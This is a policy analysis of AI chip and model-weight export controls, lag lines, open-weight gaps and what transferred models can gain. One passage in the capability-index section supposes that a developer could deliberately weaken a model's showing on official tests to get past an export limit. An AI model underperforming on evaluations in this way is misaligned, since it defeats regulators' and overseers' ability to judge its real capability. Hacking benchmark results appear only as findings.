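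The rule caps Chinese purchases at half of American purchases, but it applies the cap to each type of chip separately. The limit on H200s therefore depends only on American purchases of H200s, not on purchases of the newer chips that American companies also buy. The House committee's proposed 10% cap would have covered all types of chip together.

### What China bought

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. By May 2026 the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

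China's limits on imports were the larger obstacle. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could get permission to buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. The officials wanted companies to give priority to Chinese chips for running models.

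Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November without explaining it or saying whether it was permanent, according to another Reuters story, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026). Nvidia also left the chips out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

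Nvidia did not say how many chips it had sold. In the autumn of 2025, a server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan in mainland China, or very roughly $37,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would pay for about 65,000 chips, and somewhat more if Nvidia charged less for the chips alone. That estimate fits the reports of several companies with 10,000 each, but it is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 in Hong Kong, which would be worth $15 billion even at $25,000 each. Nvidia may have sold some of them in other quarters or not yet counted them as sales, or the two people who gave Reuters the figure may have been wrong.

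The price of a server had tripled to more than 6 million yuan by the end of October 2026, which shows how much Chinese companies wanted the chips. So Lutnick and Huang were right that Chinese developers still depended on Nvidia, at least for training. But the Chinese government did not want that dependence to grow, and it could limit imports whatever its companies preferred. It reserved the H200 for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, which kept the market for running models open to its own chipmakers.

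Chinese companies could also buy in quantity without the H200. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complied with export rules, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. If the card falls outside the limits in the same way as other graphics cards, its TPP must be below 4,800. Three million cards could then have a combined TPP of up to 14.4 billion, equal to about 900,000 H200s. The real figure may be much lower, and graphics cards usually have slower connections, which makes them less suitable for training large models. Still, the 2023 rule does not cap how many such cards a company can buy.

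### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also design their own AI chips and have a foreign manufacturer make them. In 2024, analysts found a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei AI chip, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Huawei had apparently obtained it through another company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded to this problem by requiring contract manufacturers to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless its designer was on an approved list or the manufacturer could show otherwise. One way to show this was to check the design's technical characteristics, so Chinese designers could still order chips that appeared to fall below the limits.

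Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, warned in June 2026 that front companies for Chinese firms could exploit this gap by ordering custom chips from manufacturers such as TSMC. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked the bureau to act, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). They argued that leaving the gap open would undermine every other restriction on China's access to computing power.

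A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule narrows the ways manufacturers can overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that TSMC responded by halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence. Some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process, but they can now generally use only 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without the fast memory and advanced packaging that AI chips need.

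These designers are now at least seven generations behind TSMC's 2-nanometre process, while the US government will still consider licences for a finished Nvidia chip that is one or two generations old. This policy makes sense if the aim is to sell China chips without helping it develop its own. The policy also sends Chinese designers to SMIC, which has little spare capacity at 7 nanometres.

The rule also covers rented computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Unlike the thresholds for single chips, this one directly limits quantity, and about 760 H200s or 200 B300s reach it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company cannot stay below the limit by dividing its chips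 among several buildings.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributed the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely point out that others wrote their rules. Together with reports that Kessler was in a hurry to approve H200s, this suggests that the administration was divided over how much computing power China should get.

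### Does the limit move by itself?

No American rule automatically raises the performance limit for AI chips when better chips appear. The January limits are fixed, and in 2023 the bureau promised only to review such figures regularly. Nvidia planned to start selling Rubin, its next generation of chips, in the second half of 2026, which would put the H200 another generation behind.

Officials have nevertheless kept the limit at a similar distance from the best chip so far. In October 2022, the threshold of 4,800 was about 30% of the H100's TPP. In January 2026, the limit of 21,000 was 35% of the B300's. The two limits work differently, since exporters still need a licence above 4,800, while officials now merely consider applications up to 21,000. With 16-bit numbers, the 2026 limit was more than half of the B300's performance. Still, assuming a limit of about a third of the best chip's TPP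 would have predicted fairly well what China could buy.

Members of Congress have mostly tried to restrict officials' freedom to raise the limit. The SAFE Chips Act, which senators introduced in December 2025, would require the Commerce Department for 30 months to refuse licences for chips better than those China could already buy. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block chip sales, as it can with arms sales. An earlier proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips. Congress left it out of the 2025 defence bill, but the January rule's conditions on supply follow the same idea.

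The quantity cap is the only part of the January rule that adjusts automatically. For each H200 an American customer buys, Nvidia can apply to sell half that chip's computing power to China. As American customers switch to newer chips, the cap on H200s will stop growing.

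## How a lag line for AI models could be drawn

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued export controls on AI model weights. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, calls them the first such controls. Companies never had to comply with them, but the rules are still probably the most detailed attempt to define which AI models a country may export and how that limit should move over time.

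### The January 2025 controls

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) covered the weights of closed models (those with private weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and officials would normally refuse one unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from those places could receive the weights without a licence if they kept them in a highly secure facility outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. Companies from other friendly countries, such as Singapore and Israel, could expect a refusal.

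The controls covered model weights but not the use of the models. Approved data centres abroad could still offer access through an API, an interface that lets a customer send requests to a model without holding its weights. A company in Singapore could therefore use the best American model as a service but could not keep a copy.

BIS chose training computation because it considered it a reasonable proxy for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The threshold was about twice the computation developers had used to train the most advanced models at the time. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) reports that BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria.

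The line was therefore ahead of the frontier, though not by much, whereas COCOM and Taiwan had withheld products that already existed. If training computation grows 4.5-fold a year, it doubles every five to six months, and Kumar and Manning counted two public models above 10^26 by April 2025.

Officials wanted controls in place before the next generation of AI models arrived. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* (2025) quotes a draft of the controls dated 10 December 2024, which defined "the next generation of models" as those trained with 10^26 operations. Government experts expected these models to make it significantly easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, among other dangers.

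### How the line would have moved

The rule did not control published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". This exemption applied even to models above 10^26 operations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* points out. The line was therefore

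line = max(10^26, C),

where *C* is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on the benchmarks, and matching it takes 3 × 10^26 operations. A company could then export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations without a licence. If a Chinese developer publishes a model that scores 65 and takes 5 × 10^26 operations to match, the line immediately moves up to 5 × 10^26, without a decision by any American official.

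Better training methods could also lower the line. If they halved the computation needed to score 65, *C* would drop to 2.5 × 10^26, and some exempt models would need a licence again. The line's position would have depended heavily on whose training methods officials assumed. A developer with unusually efficient methods could surpass the best open model with less computation than most others would need to match it.

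The exemption applied the foreign availability principle automatically, without a formal study. A company could classify its own model or ask BIS to confirm that it was exempt.

Deciding which open model was best would have been harder, because one passage of the rule refers to an "aggregate" of benchmarks and another to an "average", and a weighted index can rank two models differently from a simple average. Law firms also disagreed about how much private training a company could add to an open model before the result needed a licence. WilmerHale put the allowance at 10^25 operations or 10% of the training, whichever was higher, and Perkins Coie put it at 2.5 × 10^25 or 25%.

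The December draft also contained an explicit lag, but for computing clusters. Approved companies could build clusters in countries outside the group of close partners, up to a size "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the largest that BIS expected anyone to build. The limit was equivalent to about 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2027, growing 2.8-fold a year. At that pace, a cluster one year behind is about 35% of the size of the largest. But officials set the limits in advance, based on a forecast. If companies built faster than the forecast, approved clusters would be more than a year behind.

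### Rescission and what followed

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole framework. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says that the framework would have held back American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. None of these reasons was about whether 10^26 was the right threshold or whether the line should follow open-weight models, so the rescission is weak evidence of how well such a line would have worked.

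BIS promised a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster, its November 2026 rule restored some earlier licence requirements for advanced chips and added new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. The main provisions concern chips, chip design and rented computing power, so the United States is controlling the means of training a model more than the finished model.

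US oversight of the models themselves is mostly informal. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models. Tech Brew reported that the government did not plan to publish it and had apparently left out open-weight models. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, a newsletter commentary, argues that the limits on access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model have no basis in statute and last only while the White House keeps up informal pressure and Mythos stays well ahead of the best open-weight model. If so, these informal limits depend on the gap between open and closed models, as the January 2025 line did.

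### Four possible yardsticks

**Training computation** is a practical measure because a developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model, but it is a poor guide to capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering, so part of their advantage comes from computation they use after training, which a training threshold doesn't count.

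**Months since release** are much easier to check. But the developer chooses the release date, and officials would have to decide whether a preview for a few selected customers counts as a release. The measure also ignores differences between models of the same age. It would block the export of a small model released last month but allow the export of a more capable flagship from two years ago. On Epoch's figures, a twelve-month delay withholds 14 points of progress at the recent pace but only 6 at the pace of non-reasoning models.

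**Position on a capability index** comes closest to what governments care about, but the scores are uncertain. Epoch gives a 90% confidence interval of 133.0 to 138.0 for OpenAI's o1-mini and 145.3 to 148.5 for its later o3. At 14 points a year, these intervals span roughly three to four months of progress. That uncertainty is tolerable for a lag of several years, but with a lag of six months, many models would be too close to the line to classify.

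Scores also depend on the tests. The Chinese developer Z.ai placed its open-weight model GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software engineering test. Developers normally want high scores, but an export rule would give a company that wanted to sell a model abroad a reason to prefer a low one. The company could put less effort into bringing out the model's abilities during the official test.

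**The best open-weight model** is an attractive yardstick because restricting models below that level withholds little that a recipient can't download. But whoever publishes that model controls the line. Chinese developers such as Z.ai and DeepSeek have recently provided much of the competition at the top of the open-weight field, so the Chinese government could raise an American export limit by encouraging a release, or keep it from rising by telling Chinese companies not to publish.

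A lag line based on an average score can also miss a dangerous strength in one area. Open-weight models seem to trail closed ones by more in hacking than in general ability, so a closed model that only matched the best open one overall could be exempt despite being considerably better at hacking. The January 2025 rule was vulnerable to this problem because it used a combined score. It then had to convert that score into a number of training operations, which added a second source of error.

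### What counts as a generation

Officials can dispute whether TSMC's A16 process is a new generation of chips, and AI models are harder to sort into generations because they have no equivalent of the nanometre. Developers name their own models, and how much changes from one named version to the next varies.

Epoch AI put the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 at around 7 index points, and later put the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8. The second step was at least as large as the first, although its name suggests half a generation. Under a two-generation rule, Claude Opus 4.6 could be shared as soon as Opus 4.8 comes out if officials count every numbered release as a generation, but not until Opus 6 if they count only whole numbers.

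Counting every release would also make the lag very short. If a developer releases a numbered version every three months, a model two generations old is only six to nine months old. BIS's draft avoided this by treating a generation as 12 months, which in effect makes the rule a lag in months.

A model's name doesn't always identify one version, either. Epoch lists one entry as "Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)" because Google released several versions of that model under the same name. A single version can also have more than one score, because many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. Epoch tested OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, for example. An official comparing two generations would have to specify the version and the setting for both.

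The hardest question is how to define N, the current best model, when developers keep stronger models to themselves. If N is the best model on general sale, a company that holds back its strongest model makes the real lag longer than the official one. If N is the best model in existence, officials need to know what unreleased models each company has. A company could then get permission to export its current flagship by showing officials a better unreleased model. TSMC appears to have won approval for its Nanjing factory in a similar way, by promising a newer process at home. But TSMC later had to open a publicly visible factory, whereas an AI company might never release its better model.

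### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Several organisations measured the gap in 2026:

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General capability since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, evaluation in April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capability | about 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 on another general index | 3.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
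| Epoch AI, September | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The average of four months comes from Epoch AI, which also found a gap of 8 points on its index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

The two figures don't fit together as neatly as they seem to. At 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months, not four. Part of the explanation is probably how researchers count the months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple definition:

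gap = D − T,

where *D* is the release date of an open model and *T* is the date on which a closed model first scored at least as high. GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the first closed model to reach that level was GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. By then, however, Claude Fable 5 was at 60. A sudden jump by the best closed model makes the gap in points larger, but leaves *D* − *T* unchanged. A short gap in months therefore doesn't mean that open models are about to catch up with the frontier.

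When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it found a gap of eight months, twice Epoch's average of four. CAISI compared only publicly released models, so the gap with the best models inside American companies may be longer. CAISI's figure may be higher than Epoch's partly because developers tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would bring Epoch's figure close to CAISI's, though this could be a coincidence. The gap may also be overstated, according to the same analysis, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured service makes a model look worse than it is.

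The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the October estimate of six to seven months, at the upper end of AISI's range. The general gap seems to have widened a little while the hacking gap narrowed, but the tests and models differ too much to call either a firm trend.

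Together, the estimates suggest a gap of about four to eight months. A government that allowed exports of closed models after 12 months would usually be releasing models weaker than ones the recipient could already download. To offer something more capable, it would need a lag shorter than the gap. The January 2025 exemption would have tied the licence-free level to the same gap, with no minimum. If a developer had published a frontier model, every closed model up to that level would have become exempt the same day.

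### What twelve or eighteen months withhold

At the pace in METR's November 2026 report, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a lag of *L* months creates a gap of 2^(L/3.6) in the length of task a model can complete. Twelve months contain 3.3 doublings and eighteen contain five. Suppose the best model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 32 hours:

| Lag | Gap in task length | Time horizon of the older model |
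|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2-fold | about 15 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7-fold | about 7 hours |
| 12 months | 10-fold | about 3 hours |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 1 hour |

Lengthening the lag from 12 to 18 months more than triples the gap. With the 12-month lag, the recipient gets a model that can do a morning's work when the best model can do most of a week's work. The first two rows correspond to the range of estimates for open-weight models, although those estimates come from other tests and may not apply to task length.

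A change in the pace of progress matters just as much. In March 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace, a one-year lag gives only a threefold gap. A government that had chosen 12 months on that basis would now be withholding three times as much as it intended.

These figures are only illustrative, because METR has changed its tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to build longer ones as models improved. Comparisons between old and new models therefore partly reflect differences between the tests. A model that is ten times behind on software tasks may also be much closer on other tasks, such as translation.

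### Proposals to share models with other states

Researchers have proposed several ways for leading countries to share AI with others, usually called benefit sharing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. It would work with leading AI companies to provide "appropriate technology", which could mean an older or smaller model, but the proposal is based on what users need rather than how far behind the frontier they should be.

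Other proposals would share the technology among members. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a treaty organisation, open to all countries, that would divide the benefits of its AI research fairly among participants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led project with allied governments and companies. Members could use its model through a central API, or hold copies of the weights so that it would run faster and more efficiently in several countries. The project would need security that could withstand espionage by other states. Allies would get a frontier model, and their access would depend on membership rather than the model's age.

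Sharing can also be a reward for accepting safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues that sharing could persuade countries behind the frontier to sign a treaty, and cites work by Dennis and colleagues suggesting that leading countries might also join to gain market share. The paper also describes a proposal by Trager and colleagues for an international organisation that would certify countries that meet its standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

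None of these proposals appears to specify a lag, whether in months, generations or capability. Their main purpose is to widen access or give countries a reason to join, and a year-old model would be a weak incentive if a better one was free to download. Offering older weights along with API access to newer models would be more attractive, but these plans don't propose this combination.

American export policy doesn't set a lag for models either. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme promoting exports of complete packages of American AI technology, including chips, models and applications. The order doesn't require the models to be older. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security again said that it wanted to promote "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". The 12-month lag in the December 2024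 draft is the nearest official precedent, but it limited the clusters on which foreign countries could train models, not the age of the models they could receive.

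## What an older AI model can still do after it is transferred

Rules that release older models rest on the assumptions that a model stays about as capable as it was at release and that being well behind the frontier makes it fairly safe to share. The first assumption mostly held for computers. A mainframe that Moscow bought in 1985 ran at much the same speed in 1990 unless someone added hardware. Whoever holds an AI model's weights has more ways to improve it, including training it further, connecting it to better tools, giving it more computing time on each task, and training it on a stronger model's answers.

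### How much a fixed model can gain

Researchers have measured the effect of extra computing time most thoroughly. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and use far more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than testers usually allow:

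| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

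Models varied widely around the two large averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the software tests were small partly because the usual limits were already generous. Feedback also helped on Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 15.5 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't.

Hacking is the most worrying case because all ten models that AISI tested on 71 hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

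Extra computing power improves an older model's performance, but it doesn't necessarily bring the model closer to the frontier. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores with large computing budgets, and that the two oldest stopped improving earlier on FrontierMath. However, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that the gap between two models on one hacking test narrowed when each could take 600 turns instead of 300.

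Further training can raise a model's scores about as much as extra computing does on the tests where computing helps. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) compares 27 releases that developers made by training existing models further. Part of the improvement was common to the releases, and a user could get that part without retraining by applying one fixed adjustment to the original model. The six releases that improved most gained 11.6 to 16.1 points beyond this shared improvement.

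Further training by the developer can also affect what a model can do. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version under the same name finished it in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, that difference could be luck. But the later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before.

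Training a model on a stronger model's answers seems to help less than people often assume. In *One Offset, Many Models*, training on the answers of one strong release, H2O-Lightning-4B, did not pass on the extra gain that set that release apart. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether a student model without a scaffold could learn to match a teacher that had one. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools or organises its search for an answer. Students the same size as their teachers still performed worse, but larger students and students that reasoned for longer narrowed or closed the gap.

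A model that answers after brief reasoning can do only a limited amount of computation, while a search program can keep trying possibilities for as long as it needs. Under a standard assumption about computational complexity, training cannot remove the model's limit. This gives an exporter little assurance, because a recipient can get around the limit by attaching a scaffold to the older model.

Researchers mostly report these gains in points, which don't convert directly into months the way gains in task length do. Each doubling of the length of task a model can complete makes up one doubling time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that task length in hacking had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, task length grows almost sixfold over a 12-month lag. Doubling the older model's task length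 would recover 4.7 of the 12 months, and quadrupling it would recover 9.4. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months, so doubling the older model's task length would have recovered eight of the 12 months.

A reasonable guess is that a skilled recipient could make up a few months of the lag in mathematics or hacking, and almost none of it in some other fields. A few months is much of a six-month lag but only a little of a three-year one.

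### What one generation can change

Even if the transferred model never improves, whether it is safe depends on what the exporter is worried about. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Staying ahead of a rival is a frontier target, and a generation lag suits it. Stopping criminals from shutting down a power grid is a fixed-capability target, because it requires restricting a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

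OpenAI defines its highest level of hacking risk, "Critical", in absolute terms. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A model that meets this definition will still meet it after better models come out.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how quickly models can cross a line of this kind. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI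 models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An alert defender might well notice an intruder who needs 15 hours. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, but that makes the test a better guide to what a model can do after its weights are transferred, because whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards.

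A second set of tests also found a large improvement, though a less stark one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, covers attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest, "elite" challenges.

The earlier step, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, seems to have mattered much less. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, at a similar or slightly lower cost per success. A one-generation lag would therefore have withheld little of this ability when GPT-5.6 Sol was the newest model, but a great deal of it when GPT-6 Astra was.

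The models that succeeded will soon count as old. If every numbered release is a generation, GPT-6 Astra is already one behind, and an N-1 rule would allow its transfer now. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so a 12-month rule would allow its transfer in November 2027. More capable models will exist by then, but a company with defences like Zero Energy's will be no safer from GPT-6.2 Astra. Open-weight models, which trail closed models by four to seven months in hacking, could match it sooner. However, AISI cautions that the past gap doesn't predict whether they will reproduce the sudden jumps that closed models have made since April.

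### Attackers with cheap models

Attackers can cause harm without frontier models. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Security testers had built the software, a kind of scaffold, to check their clients' defences.

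The NCSC found that attackers using AI were exploiting familiar weaknesses with familiar tools, but faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply. It did not find that AI had given them new abilities. The attackers were also noisy, which makes them easier to detect for now. The agency did not say how many used open models rather than resold access to closed ones, so its finding is weak evidence about open models alone. It is better evidence that a model can do harm without being the best, as long as enough of the targets are badly defended.

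### The adaptation buffer

The best argument for a lag is that it gives defenders time. Toner calls this time an *adaptation buffer*. It starts when experts can clearly forecast that AI will have some dangerous capability, and it ends when that capability is widely available. If *K* is the first date and *W* the second,

buffer = W − K.

Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying *W*, or by bringing *K* forward through better testing and forecasting. Toner supports modest delays, including the current practice of keeping frontier models private for months or years before equivalent open ones appear, but opposes trying to stop the spread permanently. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* gives a reason to doubt that a permanent barrier would work. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They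 were enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, and AI has no comparable physical bottleneck.

As with the effective lag, the earliest supplier determines *W*, whatever the export rule allows.

Toner's argument is about criminals and terrorists, so it supports a lag for a different reason than COCOM's members had. COCOM's members wanted to keep their own weapons ahead of Soviet ones, and a delay helped them even if nobody at home used the extra time. The value of an adaptation buffer, however, depends entirely on what defenders do before it runs out.

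In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They argue that controlling who builds and gets AI becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and also blocks useful applications.

Toner stresses that she is not an expert in hacking or biology, but she suggests what the work might involve. To defend against hacking, governments could help power companies and other essential services improve their security, encourage firms to build defensive tools with the best models, and plan for recovery after a large attack. To defend against biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens.

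Defensive work can take anywhere from weeks to many years. A software company can fix a flaw quickly, but a hospital may keep an old scanner for a decade, and nobody has yet made a universal flu vaccine. A 12-month lag helps with the quick work, but defenders would need to start the slow work long before the dangerous model exists, so good forecasting would help them more there than a slightly longer delay.

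One shortcut would be to let defenders use the newest model against attackers who have an older one. Toner thinks this can work in some cases but is only part of the answer. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, is more pessimistic, at least for the short term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his view that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, because automated defences are not mature enough to rely on and an attacker has less to lose if the AI makes a mistake.

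### Do defenders use the time?

Developers have begun to create buffers deliberately. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its Astra model after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities. Days later it gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The delay gave the defenders time to prepare for a stronger model, but they were preparing with a version of Sol, the weaker model that later failed on Zero Energy.

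Software makers have used the time to fix many flaws, and AI is helping to find and repair them. Large technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update, according to Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in a month.

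The organisations that use the software have done less. Horne said AI can now exploit weaknesses that they had "tolerated for far too long", and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap". The most telling evidence is the agency's November finding that standard good practice would prevent nearly every attack it had seen. That advice is years old, so the victims had much more time to prepare than any export rule would provide, and they had not used it. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to put less of their technology on the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

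The latest buffer was also short. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. If that warning counts as the clear forecast, defenders had about three months before AI-assisted attacks began to rise. Many surely needed longer, but there is little sign that a few more months would have persuaded those who had ignored basic security. A lag is therefore most useful where a few capable organisations can act for everyone else, as software makers do.

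### Handing over weights or offering a service

A government could share the same older model by sending the weights or by letting the recipient use it as a hosted service. The choice between them may affect safety more than a few months' difference in the lag, because the recipient's ways of improving the model depend on it:

| Way to improve the model | With the weights | With a hosted service |
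|---|---|---|
| Further training | The recipient decides | Only if the provider offers it |
| Better tools | The recipient decides | Possible, but the provider can monitor the requests |
| More computing per task | As much as the recipient's hardware allows | As much as the provider allows |
| Training on a stronger model's answers | Possible with any model the recipient can query | Only if the provider does it |

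Hosting also lets the provider correct a mistake. If someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes an old model much better at hacking, the provider can restrict the service that day. Toner names such a discovery as one way her strategy could fail. An exporter of weights can't restrict them after sending them. The recipient government might guard its copy well, but the exporter would depend on that government's security and intentions for as long as the model remained dangerous.

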